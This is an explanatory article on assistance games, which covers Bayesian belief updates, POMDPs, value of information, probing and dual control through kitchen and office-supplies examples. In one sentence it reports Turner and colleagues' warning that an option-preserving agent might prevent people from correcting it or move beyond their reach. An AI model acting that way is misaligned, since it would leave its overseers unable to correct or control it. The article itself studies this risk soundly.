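# Learning what a person wants through task actions that also serve as queries

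## What does it mean to learn a person's objective while working for them?

People often hand over a job before they have said, or even worked out, exactly what they want. A robot or software assistant that takes on the job has to find out as it works. It can ask the person, watch what they do, or choose its next piece of work so that their reaction reveals something about their preferences. Research on this last approach draws on robotics, decision theory and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want).

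*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a person and a robot making a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the robot does not know which. At each step, each prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both score 1 if they make the right recipe and 0 otherwise. Malik and colleagues do not let the person name the dish, because people have trouble spelling out what they want.

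The robot, or agent, could wait until the person's choices show which dish they want, but then it wouldn't help much. It could guess, but then it would spoil half the meals. Or it could start preparing the meat, which both dishes need, and see what the person reaches for next.

### Objectives and beliefs

A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, higher for results the person likes better. The agent knows the general form of this function but not the value of its objective parameter θ, which fixes what the person wants. In the kitchen example, θ has two possible values, sandwich and soup. It can also be a number on a scale. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who needs office supplies. To that person, p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q, with θ between 0 and 1. If θ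 = 0.7, a paperclip is worth 0.7 and a staple is worth 0.3.

Human and agent each follow a policy, a rule that maps what a player has observed to what it does next. The agent also keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a person with that θ would act this way

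The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the agent calculates the right-hand side for every θ and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the agent starts out considering soup and a sandwich equally likely, and the person cooks as though she were alone. In the version that Malik and colleagues worked through, she picks any of the three ingredients with equal probability if she wants soup, and bread or meat with equal probability if she wants a sandwich. If she takes bread, the sandwich gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 and the soup gets 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.167. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.6 for the sandwich and 0.4 for the soup, so the agent only weakly favors the sandwich. If she had taken tomatoes, the agent would have known she wanted soup, because the sandwich doesn't use them.

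Both fractions, 1/2 and 1/3, are assumptions about how this person chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the update depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. An agent that expected everyone making soup to start with tomatoes would have taken the same slice of bread as proof that she wanted a sandwich.

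### People who sometimes choose badly

Real people reach for the wrong jar. If the agent assumes that they never do, one slip can rule out the true objective for good. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann-rational model of choice, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a, θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, θ))

Here s is the current situation, the sum runs over every available action a′, and Q(s, a, θ) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a now and acts well afterwards. β sets how reliably she chooses good actions. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best action.

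When one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Larger mistakes are rarer. At β = 1, the person picks the worse option 27% of the time when the gap is one unit, but only about 5% of the time when it is three.

The β an agent assumes also determines how fast it learns. Say a sandwich-maker values bread one unit above tomatoes and a soup-maker has the opposite preference. Starting from even odds, an agent that sees a person choose bread once will be 73% sure the person is making a sandwich if it assumes β = 1, and 95% sure if it assumes β = 3. An agent that assumes people are more consistent than they are will therefore become too sure too soon, and Bayes' rule doesn't correct for that unless the agent is also uncertain about β.

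### Deciding with part of the picture missing

The standard tool for choosing actions in this condition is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models one decision-maker acting over time without seeing the full state of its world. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains it with a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes stays put or goes too far when it tries to move, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, so its location is always somewhat uncertain. It keeps a belief over possible locations, updates that belief after every movement and observation, and chooses its next action from the belief alone. This is sufficient because a properly computed belief contains everything in the robot's history that bears on the current state.

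If the person in the kitchen pays no attention to the agent, the cooking problem is a POMDP too. The state consists of the dish she wants and the ingredients ready so far. The agent observes her actions, and its plan branches on them. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the agent first prepares meat. If she then prepares bread, it adds a second slice; if she prepares tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes; and if she prepares meat, it does nothing.

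A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nearly everything a robot does both changes the world and gives the robot information. Stopping to ask the way takes time, and driving on may end in a crash that reveals a dead end. An optimal plan accounts for both effects of every action, which is the formal reason an ordinary kitchen task can also serve as a question.

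### Who cannot see what

Writers on assistance use "partial observability" for several different gaps, and results about one of them need not carry over to another.

In the basic case, θ is the only thing the agent cannot see. It can see the counter, the ingredients and each move the person makes.

The agent may also be unable to observe part of the world, or may not know part of how the human behaves. For example, if bread and tomatoes share a cupboard while the meat is in the fridge, an agent that hears the cupboard door but does not see what comes out has to add up the probabilities of all the actions that fit the sound. If the human picks ingredients at random, a soup-maker opens the cupboard two times in three and a sandwich-maker one time in two, so an agent that starts from even odds ends at 57% for soup. If it had seen the human take bread, it would have favoured the sandwich. *Zero-Shot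 Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) deals with unknown behaviour. Its assistant advises someone whose reward parameters and biases are both unknown to it. A poor choice is then ambiguous, since the person may want something odd or may be making a predictable mistake.

Finally, the human may see only part of the world. If she doesn't know that the tomatoes have gone off, her reaching for them is still good evidence of what she wants but poor evidence of what would please her. The agent's actions also affect what she finds out. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation with a model in which the human and agent share one reward function and either may have an incomplete view.

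Most of the early theory assumes that the assistant lacks only one thing the human knows, the objective θ. In the 2016 model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, but only the human knows θ. *NOPA* (2023), a paper on household helpers, also assumes that both see the state of the world, and describes this assumption as common in earlier work on assistance with unknown goals. Emmons and colleagues say much the same of past analysis. Shah and colleagues defined assistance problems in 2020 broadly enough to include partial views of the world, but by Emmons and colleagues' account they did not study the consequences. Assuming that both see the state makes the mathematics far easier. It is fairly realistic when the human and assistant share a chopping board, but rather unrealistic when the assistant reads files its user has never opened.

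### Watching, asking and acting

The oldest of the three ways to learn θ is to watch the person work. In 2000, Ng and Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to take measurements of someone's behaviour over time and determine the reward function that the behaviour optimises. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that optimises it. In IRL the person only has to do her task, but the answer is rarely unique because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Early algorithms chose one by a rule of thumb. Later ones, by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007 and Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, used the Boltzmann model to weigh the candidates by probability.

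Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise two objections to using IRL to make agents helpful. The first is that an agent should not adopt the reward function it infers. A robot that watches someone stumble towards the coffee machine should learn that she wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the agent the fixed aim of maximizing her reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, harder objection is that IRL assumes the person performs the task efficiently, as an expert would alone. Making coffee quickly is a bad way to teach someone to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what the steam button does or try making a cup itself. Plain IRL does not allow for any of this because it assumes that the robot only watches and that the person acts as if unobserved.

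Asking is quicker when the question is easy to ask and answer. "Soup or sandwich?" would solve the kitchen problem in one step, which is why Malik and colleagues had to forbid it. But questions interrupt the person, and they help less when the person can't put the answer into words. Few people, for example, can say how many minutes of tidying they would trade for a better dinner.

The remaining option is for the agent to do part of the job in a way that makes the person's next move informative. Suppose the two cooks take turns, and the person picks at random among the ingredients her dish still lacks. If the counter is empty and she takes bread, the agent learns little, as the update above showed. But if the agent has already prepared one unit of meat and one of bread, the sandwich lacks only bread and the soup lacks only tomatoes, so her next move reveals which dish she wants. The agent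 has not asked her anything, and both dishes need the ingredients it prepared. A query by action is a task action that the agent picks at least partly for what the response will reveal about θ. Its value depends on how much the agent can still change afterwards, and the inference holds only if the person responds to what is on the counter.

### From hidden goals to a shared game

The formal study of such helpers owes much to *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which calls the person the "agent" and the helper the "assistant". In its hidden-goal model, a person starts each episode with one goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find, and keeps that goal for the whole episode. The two take turns, and the helper may always pass. The model is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden, since the helper sees the world and everything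 the person does. Fern and colleagues chose a fully visible world "for simplicity" and thought that extending the model to a partly visible one would be fairly straightforward. They used the Boltzmann formula as an initial model of how a new person behaves, which the helper could then refine by watching that person.

The model was tested with 12 computer science graduate students in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes. The helper could fetch, mix and heat, but it could not pour, because pouring is irreversible. With the better of two methods for choosing the helper's actions, the students performed 1,175 actions on tasks that would have taken at least 3,188 without help, an average saving of 64%. The other method saved 54%, because it tended to wait until one goal was far more probable than the rest, which reduced the savings in this kitchen. These figures compare the students with an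 ideal cook working alone. Real students working alone would presumably have wasted some moves, so the true saving may have been larger.

Both methods scored each action as if all doubt about the goal would vanish one step later, so neither placed any value on information. Fern and colleagues defend this shortcut by arguing that people who pursue a goal usually reveal it quickly, whether or not the helper tries to find out. They left explicit questions out of their experiments and found that looking further ahead brought small gains for much more computation. This is a serious reason to doubt that using actions as queries is worthwhile in everyday tasks, especially when the person's first few moves differ sharply from goal to goal.

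Even so, their helper learned from whether the person accepted its offers. In a restricted version of the model, the helper makes an offer at each step, such as opening one of four doors, and the person always accepts if it suits her goal. The helper aims only to have its offer accepted, so it picks the one that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their prior probability. As a by-product, each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited half or more of it, the refusal rules out all those goals. If the offer suited less than half, whatever the person does instead also suits less than half, and only the goals that fit her action remain possible. With eight equally likely goals, the helper can therefore be wrong at most three times.

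This model gives the person no reason to help the helper. Her policy is a fixed rule that depends on her goal and the state of the world, and Fern and colleagues say that she is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second player who earns the same reward as the agent, so she gains whenever it understands her better. She may now accept a slower first step because it shows her goal more clearly. This creates a difficulty that researchers still study. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes two partners with identical interests and no common language, who must use the same actions both to do the work and to tell each other what the work is.

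## How can a task action also be a question?

An agent choosing what to do next may have to compare preparing the meat, asking the person which dish she wants, and putting tomatoes within her reach to see if she takes them. Decision theory scores each option by the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can afterward. This section assumes that the person follows a fixed rule that the agent knows. She may react to what is on the counter, but she doesn't choose her reactions to teach the agent.

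### The Bellman equation over beliefs

When an agent can see everything, the Bellman equation splits the value of an action into the reward it brings now and the value of the situation it leads to. Kaelbling and colleagues apply the same equation to beliefs:

Q(b, a) = r(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′)

V(b) = the largest Q(b, a) over all actions a

Here b is the agent's current belief, a is an action, and o is something the agent might observe afterwards. The immediate reward r(b, a) is the average reward for a across the possible objectives, weighted by their probabilities in b. The sum is over every possible observation, and b′ is the agent's belief after using Bayes' rule to update b on a and o. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but the kitchen examples that follow use γ = 1.

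The agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so r(b, a) equals the reward it can really expect. It therefore can't earn reward merely by believing that things are going well, though Kaelbling and colleagues admit that r(b, a) may seem to allow this. This argument fails if the agent's model of the person is wrong.

Information has value even though the equation has no term for curiosity, because V is higher where the agent is surer. Suppose the agent must cook dish A or dish B, and the right dish earns a reward of 10 while the wrong one earns nothing. If b is the probability that the person wants A, cooking A is worth 10b and cooking B is worth 10(1 − b). V(b) is the larger of the two, so its graph is V-shaped, with a low point of 5 at b = 0.5 and a height of 10 at either end. For longer plans, Kaelbling and colleagues show that the value of each complete plan is also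 a straight line in b, and that V follows the upper edge of all these lines, which can only bend upwards.

An agent's present belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold after an observation. If we plot the best reward it can expect against its belief, the curve bends upwards, so the average height at those later beliefs is never less than the height at the present one. The difference is the value of information, the expected gain in reward from deciding after an observation rather than before it. Since this is never negative, a free observation can't make a lone decision-maker worse off on average. Emmons and colleagues extend this classic theorem to two players.

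Some theories of action add a separate reward for learning. In active inference, agents minimise expected free energy, which includes a term that rewards each plan for the uncertainty it is expected to remove, as Corva (2026) explains in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. An agent that already maximises expected reward over its beliefs doesn't need this bonus, and adding it would make the agent give up task reward to learn facts it can't use.

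*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in which a person knows things that the planner's records lack. In one task, the planner must choose the most profitable candy blend. With every fact correct, the best profit is $2,800. With the outdated price of glucose syrup, the best profit would appear to be $3,250, but the best blend would be the same. The true price of glucose syrup therefore isn't worth asking about, since it wouldn't change what the planner should do. The true price of maltose can be worth asking about because it does change the best blend.

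### A kitchen example with numbers

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the person wants dish A and a 0.4 chance that she wants dish B. Again, the reward is 10 for the right dish and 0 for the wrong one. If the agent had to choose now, it would cook A, for an expected reward of 6. It could first prepare something both dishes need, out of her sight. This doesn't reduce the reward, but the agent learns nothing about which dish she wants, so it still has to guess afterwards and the expected reward is still 6.

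It could ask her. The interruption costs 2 and she always answers correctly, so this is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

Or it could lay out the ingredients for both dishes, at a cost of 0.5, and see which set she picks up. She picks up the right one 90% of the time. The chance that she wants A and picks up A's ingredients is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the chance that she wants B but picks up A's by mistake is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. She therefore picks up A's ingredients 58% of the time, and when she does, the probability that she wants A is 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.931. She picks up B's ingredients the other 42% of the time, and the probability that she wants B is then 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.857. Either way the agent should cook what she picked up, so the value is

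0.58 × 9.31 + 0.42 × 8.57 − 0.5 = 9 − 0.5 = 8.5

| What the agent does | Cost | Chance of the right dish | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks A at once | 0 | 60% | 6 |
| Does hidden common preparation, then guesses | 0 | 60% | 6 |
| Asks aloud | 2 | 100% | 8 |
| Lays out both sets of ingredients | 0.5 | 90% | 8.5 |

Laying out the ingredients is the better choice, even though the agent learns less from it than from asking. The spoken question yields 0.97 bits of information and the person's choice of ingredients only about 0.51, so an agent that only wanted to learn as much as possible would ask. But the doubt that remains after she picks reduces the agent's reward by only 1 on average, while interrupting her would reduce it by 1.5.

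If she picks up the right set with probability p, laying out is worth 10p − 0.5, which exceeds 8 when p is above 0.85. More generally, the action beats a perfectly answered question when the expected loss from misreading her is smaller than the difference between the penalties for asking and acting. If the right dish were worth 100, laying out would be better only when p is above 0.985, so at 90% reliability the agent should ask.

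Laying out beats cooking A at once only when p is above 0.65. At p = 0.55, seeing her take A's ingredients would raise the probability of A to 0.647, and seeing her take B's would lower it to 0.551. The agent would learn something but cook A either way, so laying out would waste 0.5.

These results depend heavily on the model of the person. Under the Boltzmann model, if picking up the right set is worth one unit more to her than picking up the wrong one, 90% reliability corresponds to β of about 2.2. If her true β is 1.5, she picks correctly only 82% of the time, and laying out is worth about 7.7. An agent that assumed 2.2 would still prefer laying out to asking the question, even though the question is worth 8.

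### How good are spoken questions?

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the same calculation to decide when an agent built on a large language model (LLM) should interrupt its user. The model proposes a few questions, each with a limited set of answers. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change its belief, then calculates how much asking would improve its final choice. It subtracts the burden on the user and asks the question with the highest remaining value if that value is positive. Otherwise it commits to a choice.

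Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule on guessing an animal (worth 1 if correct), diagnosing a disease (worth 10), recommending flights, and shopping from vague requests. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, but somebody has to retune that threshold whenever the stakes or the burden of asking change. The value-of-information rule includes both directly. However, its agents can only ask or commit, and committing ends the exchange, so they can't count the reaction a piece of work might provoke as part of its value.

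The kitchen example makes spoken questions look better than they are by assuming perfect answers. If answers were right only 90% of the time, asking would be worth 7, well below laying out the ingredients. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people answered a planning agent's questions and reviewed its plans. After an incorrect plan, people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a standard LLM playing the user. This gap suggests that tests with simulated users overstate how reliable talking is, though the 43% can't be used directly in the kitchen calculation because it isn't an error rate for direct questions.

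Knowing how to value questions also doesn't guarantee asking the right ones. Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't change it. The four frontier LLMs they tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't.

### Probes, provisional work and delays

Laying out both sets of ingredients is a probe. Before committing to either dish, the agent arranges things so that people with different objectives will respond differently. A good probe makes those responses as different as possible. Laying out only the ingredients that both dishes need would be a poor probe, because she would pick them up whichever dish she wanted.

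An agent can also act on its best guess where the person can see the result and correct it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the block-building game Minecraft without telling it the design. In one case it built the walls too tall. When the human player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest of the row itself. A wrong block loses a point, but removing it earns the point back, so the mistake wastes only time. The episode shows that the assistant can learn from a correction, but not that it built the walls too tall in order to get one, which would make them a query by action.

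In the kitchen, suppose the agent starts cooking A in full view. If she wants B, she stops it 90% of the time, and switching dishes costs 3. If she wants A, she never interferes. This is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 8.52

which is almost the same as laying out both sets. Her silence is informative too, since it raises the probability of A from 0.6 to about 0.94. If the agent had started out 80% sure of A, the provisional start would be worth 9.26, while laying out would still be worth 8.5. At even odds the provisional start would drop to 8.15. So a draft suits an agent that already has a good guess, and a probe suits one that doesn't.

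In Tang and colleagues' sessions, people reviewed agents' plans for 22 tasks. About 33% of the initial plans were impossible to carry out, and corrections reduced this to about 8% after at most two rounds of rejection and revision. But the agents had been told that their initial plan would be put into effect, so Tang and colleagues score that plan separately and treat the later improvement as recovery. Using a plan as a question does little harm if the person rejects it on paper, but much more if the drivers have already left.

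Sometimes the best move is to delay the choice and do only work that keeps several objectives within reach. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse an agent that will learn the true objective at some later time, whatever it does meanwhile. They compare it to a restaurant getting ready before any customers have ordered, and to a driver without a passenger who waits where many likely trips could begin. They prove that the agent's expected return is the sum of two parts:

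- the reward it collects before it learns the objective, averaged over the possible objectives;
- the reward it could earn afterwards from the position it has reached, again averaged over the possible objectives.

If the objective arrives with the same probability q at every step, the agent can treat each state s as though it paid

(1 − q) × average reward in s + q × average best future reward from s

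with the discount factor reduced from γ to (1 − q)γ. When q is small, the agent should mostly work towards what is best on average. When q is large, it should mostly keep its options open.

Hidden common preparation was worth only 6 in the kitchen example because the agent learned nothing while it worked. If there were an even chance that she would mention the dish while the agent was chopping, the preparation would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, as much as asking her. Starting A at once would lose the chance to use what she says. Delaying that choice makes her remark more useful, though no more likely.

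The assumption that the agent can't affect when it learns the objective matters a lot here. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent trying to preserve its own options in a shared environment might prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it easily.

### Acting and learning in one policy

A simpler design would learn the reward function first and optimise it afterwards. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes a naive version that alignment researchers once discussed, in which inverse reinforcement learning is run on a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and an AI is then trained to maximise the resulting reward function. In active reward learning, the agent chooses which questions to ask the person, but it still learns the reward function separately from doing the task.

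Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that a single policy should both learn what the person wants and act on it. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they rely on the fact that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant for her is the same as solving a POMDP. This holds even if she reacts to what the agent does, as long as the rule behind her reactions stays the same. She can then be treated mathematically as part of the environment, so the Bellman equation over beliefs gives the value of everything the agent can do, including talking to her.

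Shah and colleagues treat active reward learning as a special case of this model with two phases. The agent can only ask questions in the first phase, where the answers don't change the world, and can only act in the second. An agent without this restriction could still follow any two-phase plan, so its best policy must be at least as good as the best two-phase plan. This argument doesn't show that the unrestricted agent ever does better, so Shah and colleagues use examples to show that it can.

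In the main kitchen example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is too busy to answer questions. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. A sensible robot makes the dough, since every pie needs it, and waits to start the filling until it can ask. If she is still busy when time runs out, it guesses. A robot that had to finish learning before it started cooking would either stand idle or guess too early.

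The best question can also depend on how the job has gone so far. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a planner schedules door-to-door rides for two vehicles. They measure the importance of each missing fact by how much even the safest plan could lose without it, as a share of the best plan's value. When the planner has only the records, not knowing that one vehicle must return by 10:00 rather than 11:40 risks a 35% loss. Once it has all the other missing facts, the risk is under 1%. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride risks no loss when the planner has only the records, but 14% once it has the other facts. During a question phase, the planner can choose each question based on the previous answers, but it can't take account of facts that emerge only when the vehicles are on the road.

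### Steering and probing

Control theorists studied this problem decades before anyone wrote about assistance games. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum began to study controllers for systems whose properties are not fully known, such as an industrial plant whose response to inputs nobody has measured exactly. The controller has to steer the plant towards its target, and it may also have to disturb the plant to learn how it responds. Feldbaum called this dual control. As Corva recounts, dynamic programming gives the best dual controller in principle, but the calculation is usually intractable.

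Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, strip the problem down to one unknown number θ:

y = θu + e

The controller chooses an input u and observes the output y, which includes random noise e with variance 1. If the controller's uncertainty about θ has variance P before an observation, the variance afterward is P / (1 + Pu²). With u = 0, the output is pure noise and the controller learns nothing, just as the agent learned nothing from preparing food out of sight. Starting from P = 1, an input of 1 cuts the variance to 0.5, and an input of 2 cuts it to 0.2.

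Suppose the ideal input equals θ and the controller's loss at each step is the squared distance between its input and θ. Its best estimate of θ is 0. If it always acts as though its estimate were correct, it keeps choosing u = 0 and learns nothing. The loss averages 1 per step, or 10 over ten steps. If it instead starts with u ≈ 1.41, the average loss on the first step is 3, but the variance falls to one third. The other nine steps then add at most one third each, for a total of at most 6. With only two steps, the same probe would raise the total from 2 to at least about 3.3, because only one later step benefits from it.

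Acting as though the current estimate were the truth is called certainty equivalence. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse showed that it is optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs if the controller's inputs have no dual effect, meaning that they can move the system but can't change how accurately the controller will know its state. They also thought this condition was necessary, but Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in that part of the proof and a counterexample.

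Corva gives an example in which a dual effect arises just because sensor noise depends on position. A controller can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and a sensor then measures its position. If the sensor is equally noisy everywhere, both choices yield the same amount of information. But if the noise variance is 1 + x² at position x, staying yields about three times as much information as moving.

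Probing can also be worthless even when inputs affect what the controller learns. Suppose that, in Wang and colleagues' model, the controller will later incur a cost of θ², whatever it does. If its estimate of θ is m, the expected cost is m² + P. A probe that reduces P raises the expected value of m² by the same amount, so the expected cost doesn't change. Wang and colleagues show, under some regularity conditions, that information has no effect on expected future cost precisely when that cost is an average of the costs the controller would incur for each known value of θ, so that being told θ in advance would not lower its cost on average. The glucose syrup price is a fact of this sort.

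### When asking first loses nothing

A separate question phase does no harm if the person is available at the start and gives free, accurate answers to everything that could matter. In the kitchen example, asking would then be worth 10, and no plan can do better. Emmons and colleagues prove a related result for an unusual kind of query by action, in which the assistant hides information from the human to see what she chooses without it. The assistant has no incentive to do this if she can tell it her preferences.

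Even when questions take time or effort, an early question phase loses nothing if three conditions hold. First, the work must reveal nothing that would improve later decisions, either because it has no dual effect or because the agent couldn't use what it learned. Second, nothing that happens during the work can make a question unnecessary or raise a new one. Third, the person must be as easy to reach at the start as later. A customer ordering from a short menu comes close to meeting all three. The pie example fails the third condition because the person is hard to reach at the start, and the ingredients example fails the first because the work is a source of information.

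The loss can be tiny even when the conditions fail. In the ingredients example with p = 0.85, asking first and relying on her pick are each worth exactly 8. An agent that could combine the two would lay out both sets and cook A if she picked up A's ingredients. If she picked up B's, the probability that she wanted B would be only 0.79, so the agent would ask her, which reduces the value by 2. This plan is worth 8.04 overall, 0.04 more than either approach alone.

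## Why model the interaction as a game?

So far the person has followed a fixed rule, and the agent has planned around it. But a person who knows that the agent is learning from her has a reason to change her rule and act more informatively, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes. Once each adapts to the other, neither can work out a best plan without predicting what the other will do.

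### The parts of an assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), as a list of parts:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

Their office-supplies example has just two moves. The human makes two items, and then the agent makes a much larger batch.

| Part | What it is | In the office-supplies example |
|---|---|---|
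| S | the possible states of the world | the paperclips and staples she owns, and whose turn it is |
| Aᴴ | the human's possible actions | make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| Aᴿ | the agent's possible actions | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | new items always join the stock |
| Θ | the possible values of θ | every number from 0 to 1 |
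| R | the shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each new paperclip, 1 − θ for each new staple |
| P₀ | the probability of each starting state and θ | no stock yet, every θ equally likely |
| γ | the discount factor | 1 |

Θ can be tiny, as in the kitchen with its two dishes, or enormous, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, where it has about 10⁴⁰⁰ members.

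The game starts with a random draw of the initial state and θ from P₀. As before, only the human learns θ, while both players see the state and each other's actions. Both earn the same reward, but the agent's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so the agent can't infer θ from the reward.

Both players also know P₀. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that this lets either of them calculate what the agent should believe under any particular human policy. The human's best action can therefore depend on the agent's current belief as well as on θ and the state; for example, she needn't demonstrate something the agent already knows.

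The value of a pair of policies is the total reward it can expect, averaged over P₀ and any later randomness:

V(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

The model makes a strong assumption that the human and the AI system share the same reward. Economists who study employers and employees have to allow for employees with wishes of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that AI systems are different because a designer who could write down the right reward function could program it in, so the human and the system would differ only in what they know. Their model doesn't explain how to build an agent whose only aim is the human's reward.

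### Why identical interests don't settle the matter

In game theory, a game is any situation in which players' best choices depend on each other's, even if their goals do not conflict. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) describes players with a common objective as a team, and cites a classical result that sharing more information with teammates harms none of them. Players with misaligned objectives may do better by hiding or distorting what they know.

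The human in an assistance game therefore has no motive to mislead the agent about θ. But in the office-supplies example she can express θ only through the two items she makes, and their meaning isn't fixed in advance. If she makes one of each kind, what the agent should make depends on which values of θ would lead her to do that, which depends in turn on how she expects the agent to respond.

### Paperclips and staples

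If the human ignores the agent, she makes whatever is worth most to her. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ, so she makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is never better than both alternatives, and it ties with them only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behaviour demonstration by expert.

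The reward is linear in θ, so an agent that expects such a demonstration does best by acting as if θ were m, the average of the values still possible. Making 90 staples is then worth 90(1 − m), making 50 of each is worth 50, and making 90 paperclips is worth 90m. The agent should make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

If she makes two staples, θ is between 0 and 0.5, so m is 0.25 and the agent makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, if she makes two paperclips, the agent makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, the agent makes 50 of each, because an expert would do that only at θ = 0.5. These rules are the agent's best response, the policy that earns the most given what the expert does.

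A human who knows the agent's rules can add its batch to her own:

- two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)
- one of each: 1 + 50 = 51
- two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446. It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between those thresholds she should make one of each, although that would almost never be her best choice if she were working alone.

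Suppose θ = 0.49. On their own, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the agent makes 90 more, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.10 on the agent's.

The agent has no reason to change its rules in response. If the person makes two staples, the agent can now infer that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still its best choice. Its other two rules also remain best by the same reasoning. Each policy is now a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

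Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a general theorem from this example. In some assistance games, when an agent expects expert demonstrations and responds to them as well as it can, the human does better by giving a different demonstration. The gain can be small. With every θ equally likely, the expert pair averages 69 and the equilibrium averages 69.27, while an agent that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28. Signalling helps by nearly 5 when θ is close to 0.5, but only about 11% of the values of θ lie between the thresholds.

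Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried teaching on a larger task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and then the robot had to collect reward on its own from a random starting point. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. In the paper's illustrated example, the teaching demonstrator visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot came closer to the best achievable reward after teaching than after expert demonstration. Both demonstrators were algorithms, though, and the teaching one was designed around how the robot learned.

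Teaching worked best in these simulations when the robot assumed a moderately reliable human. A robot learns nothing from moves it assumes are random, but if it assumes the human always moves perfectly, it predicts the same path for many different reward functions, and she cannot show which one is hers.

### Useful actions and informative actions

Control theorists have studied the same tension since 1968, when Hans Witsenhausen published a two-step problem whose best solution is still unknown. Two controllers try to bring a number to zero. The pair is penalized for controller 1's effort in shifting the number and for the square of whatever remains at the end. Controller 1 sees the number exactly, while controller 2 sees it only through noise but can shift it without penalty. The office-supplies game is similar, since one player has the knowledge and the other has most of the power to act.

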